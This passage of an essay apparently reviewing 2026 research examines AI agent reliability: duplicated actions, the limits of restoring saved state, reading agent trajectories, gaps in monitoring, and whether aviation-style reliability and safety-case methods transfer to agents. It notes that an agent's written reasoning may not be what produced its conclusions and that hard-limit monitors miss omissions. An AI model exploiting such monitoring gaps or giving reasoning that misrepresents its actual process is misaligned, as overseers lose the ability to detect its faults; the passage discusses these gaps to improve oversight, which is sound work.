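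Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often AI agents duplicate actions. In one, leading models repeated a write that was still in progress, or that had been delivered twice, in 56% to 74% of episodes. Attaching a key to every write reduced the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. The 28% evidently covers a wider set of cases, since it is lower than the 56% to 74% range. In the other benchmark, a simple retry after a lost confirmation duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials.

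Restoring an earlier state of the agent doesn't undo what it has done elsewhere. Studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that restored agents made the same payment twice because the saved state predated the payment. A restored agent can also repeat its mistake. According to Claude's annotation of 95 failed runs, restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it.

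All this limits detection as well as repair. An airline can't run an agent three times on a customer's real booking and take a vote, so it has to run the extra attempts in a copy of its system. Detecting an error before it takes effect also matters more. One design that Wang and colleagues describe holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking them together. For the traveller's request, a program could detect that the outbox contains a flight change but no bag while the agent can still add it. But the delay is awkward when a later step needs the result of an earlier one, and the check depends on an accurate list of expected changes.

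### Complete records that a machine can read

An agent's trajectory gives investigators a much fuller record than the Therac-25 left, and a developer can repeat the task a hundred times in one night without endangering anyone. Programs can also search trajectories in bulk. Wang and colleagues counted the content-filter shutdowns this way, and they cite a dataset that pairs 50,000 agent failures with diagnoses its makers checked by replaying the runs.

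Standard monitoring uses very little of this. Bajaj notes that error rates, response times and availability checks measure whether a response arrived, and he recommends also tracking the length of answers, their similarity to earlier ones and the age of the documents the system retrieves. These additional measures don't require known correct answers, so an operator can apply them to every run. They can detect a sudden change, such as one caused by a misconfigured server, but an agent that has dropped one bag in 500 since its first day will look normal.

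Reading an agent's trajectory can reveal only so much. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies with the organizations behind the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, but concedes a weakness in the comparison. Engineers could measure the erosion of the shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, but agents have no equivalent part to measure. A trajectory shows what the agent did, and often the reasons it wrote down, but Pan and colleagues warn that this written reasoning may not be what produced the conclusion.

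Finding the mistake in a complete record is also difficult. On the collection of runs that supplied most of Wang and colleagues' material, the best automatic method identified the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. In a 2026 study they cite, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Wang and colleagues also excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters, reasoning that no person or model reads such a log in one pass. As agents take on longer tasks, more of their records will be that long.

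Replaying a run may not reproduce the original result. Rabanser and colleagues removed the deliberate randomness from the models that allow it, and results still varied between identical runs. They attribute this to small hardware and software effects, such as rounding differences and server load.

### How far reliability engineering transfers

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Several 2026 proposals for AI agents build on reliability engineering. Rabanser and colleagues took their measures from aviation and similar industries and grouped them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They suggest that a company set minimum scores before it moves an agent from a trial into real use, much as an aircraft needs certification before it enters service. They would hold an agent that acts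 alone to a stricter standard than one whose work a person approves.

Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, think the established methods still provide "a usable foundation" if engineers reinterpret some terms. For example, a repair may be retraining or a stricter permission. To demonstrate the methods, they analysed 479 disengagements, moments when a self-driving car left autonomous mode, that four companies reported from tests on Californian roads between 2017 and 2019. The reports included mileage, so they could calculate rates. Two companies clearly improved. A third, Waymo, appeared to have about 2% fewer disengagements per mile each month, but the decline could not be distinguished from no change once the analysis allowed for month-to-month variation in the counts.

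The example shows that old statistical tools can correct a hasty conclusion about a new technology. It is less informative about hidden failures, because people notice and record disengagements.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) borrows more directly from aerospace, applying the constant-rate formula for aircraft parts to agents, with task length in place of time in service. With a constant rate, an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 0.9^8, or 43%, of eight-hour tasks. The formula provides useful vocabulary but forecasts poorly, because agents' errors don't seem to arrive at a constant rate. In one experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, an agent's edits to software eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap. In the document-editing test, compounding the early losses predicted more damage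 than occurred.

Other writers think the differences outweigh the similarities. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) goes furthest in claiming that existing software methods assume changes in behaviour have interpretable causes, and that agents break this assumption. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies a similar argument to safety cases, the structured arguments that operators of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants use to justify calling a system acceptably safe for its intended use. It argues that AI systems disrupt nearly all the premises of safety cases because developers discover some capabilities only after release, and because behaviour depends heavily on prompts, tools and how people use the system. It concludes that the traditional logic is insufficient on its own, which leaves room for an adapted version.

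The objection about causes is strong against practices for repairing a failure or arguing in advance that a design is safe, because both require engineers to understand the cause. It is weak against detection, because engineers can often detect a failure without knowing its cause. Google's engineers could take a machine out of service without knowing why its core miscomputed, and a hospital reviewer can recognize harm before anyone has explained it. Most of the practices in the table above only require somebody to recognize a wrong result.

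The two camps also disagree less than their titles suggest. Rabanser and colleagues agree that the classical definition does not transfer directly. It requires a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and in their view agents have none of these yet. They propose to measure behaviour now and formalize later, and note that software reliability engineering began with counting defects. Their argument is most convincing for general assistants. An airline that uses an agent only to change bookings could supply much of what the definition requires by listing the kinds of request it accepts, counting them in last month's logs and defining a failure as a booking that differs from what the customer asked for.

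Some of the dispute concerns rating systems by their measured failure rates, a method that software engineers gave up long ago. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that safety engineers rate hardware by its measured random failures but rely on rigorous development for software, much as the FAA does. So the lack of a stable failure rate doesn't by itself put agents outside the safety engineering tradition. Khlaaf regrets that AI developers have made so little use of that tradition, but also sees major limitations in applying its methods to AI.

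Regulators seem to be moving towards transferring design principles, which doesn't depend on knowing the failure rate. According to *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in mission-critical engineering, civil aviation frameworks and spacecraft research place a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, restrict it with hard limits and keep a person supervising. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 assessment of gaps in its rules lists the lack of a test oracle among AI's problems. These documents range from research papers to a standard still in development, so they show what specialists expect to work, but there is little experience yet of whether it does.

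According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), governance researchers also study nuclear and aviation regulators, and those industries' systems for reporting accidents and near misses, as models for AI. Like hospital incident reports, these reporting systems capture few silent failures. *FailureAtlas* describes the same gap in software, where silent failures seldom reach issue trackers.

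Hard limits have a similar gap. A monitor can stop an agent from paying a refund above the permitted amount, but it won't catch an agent that leaves out a bag, because the omission doesn't break any limit.
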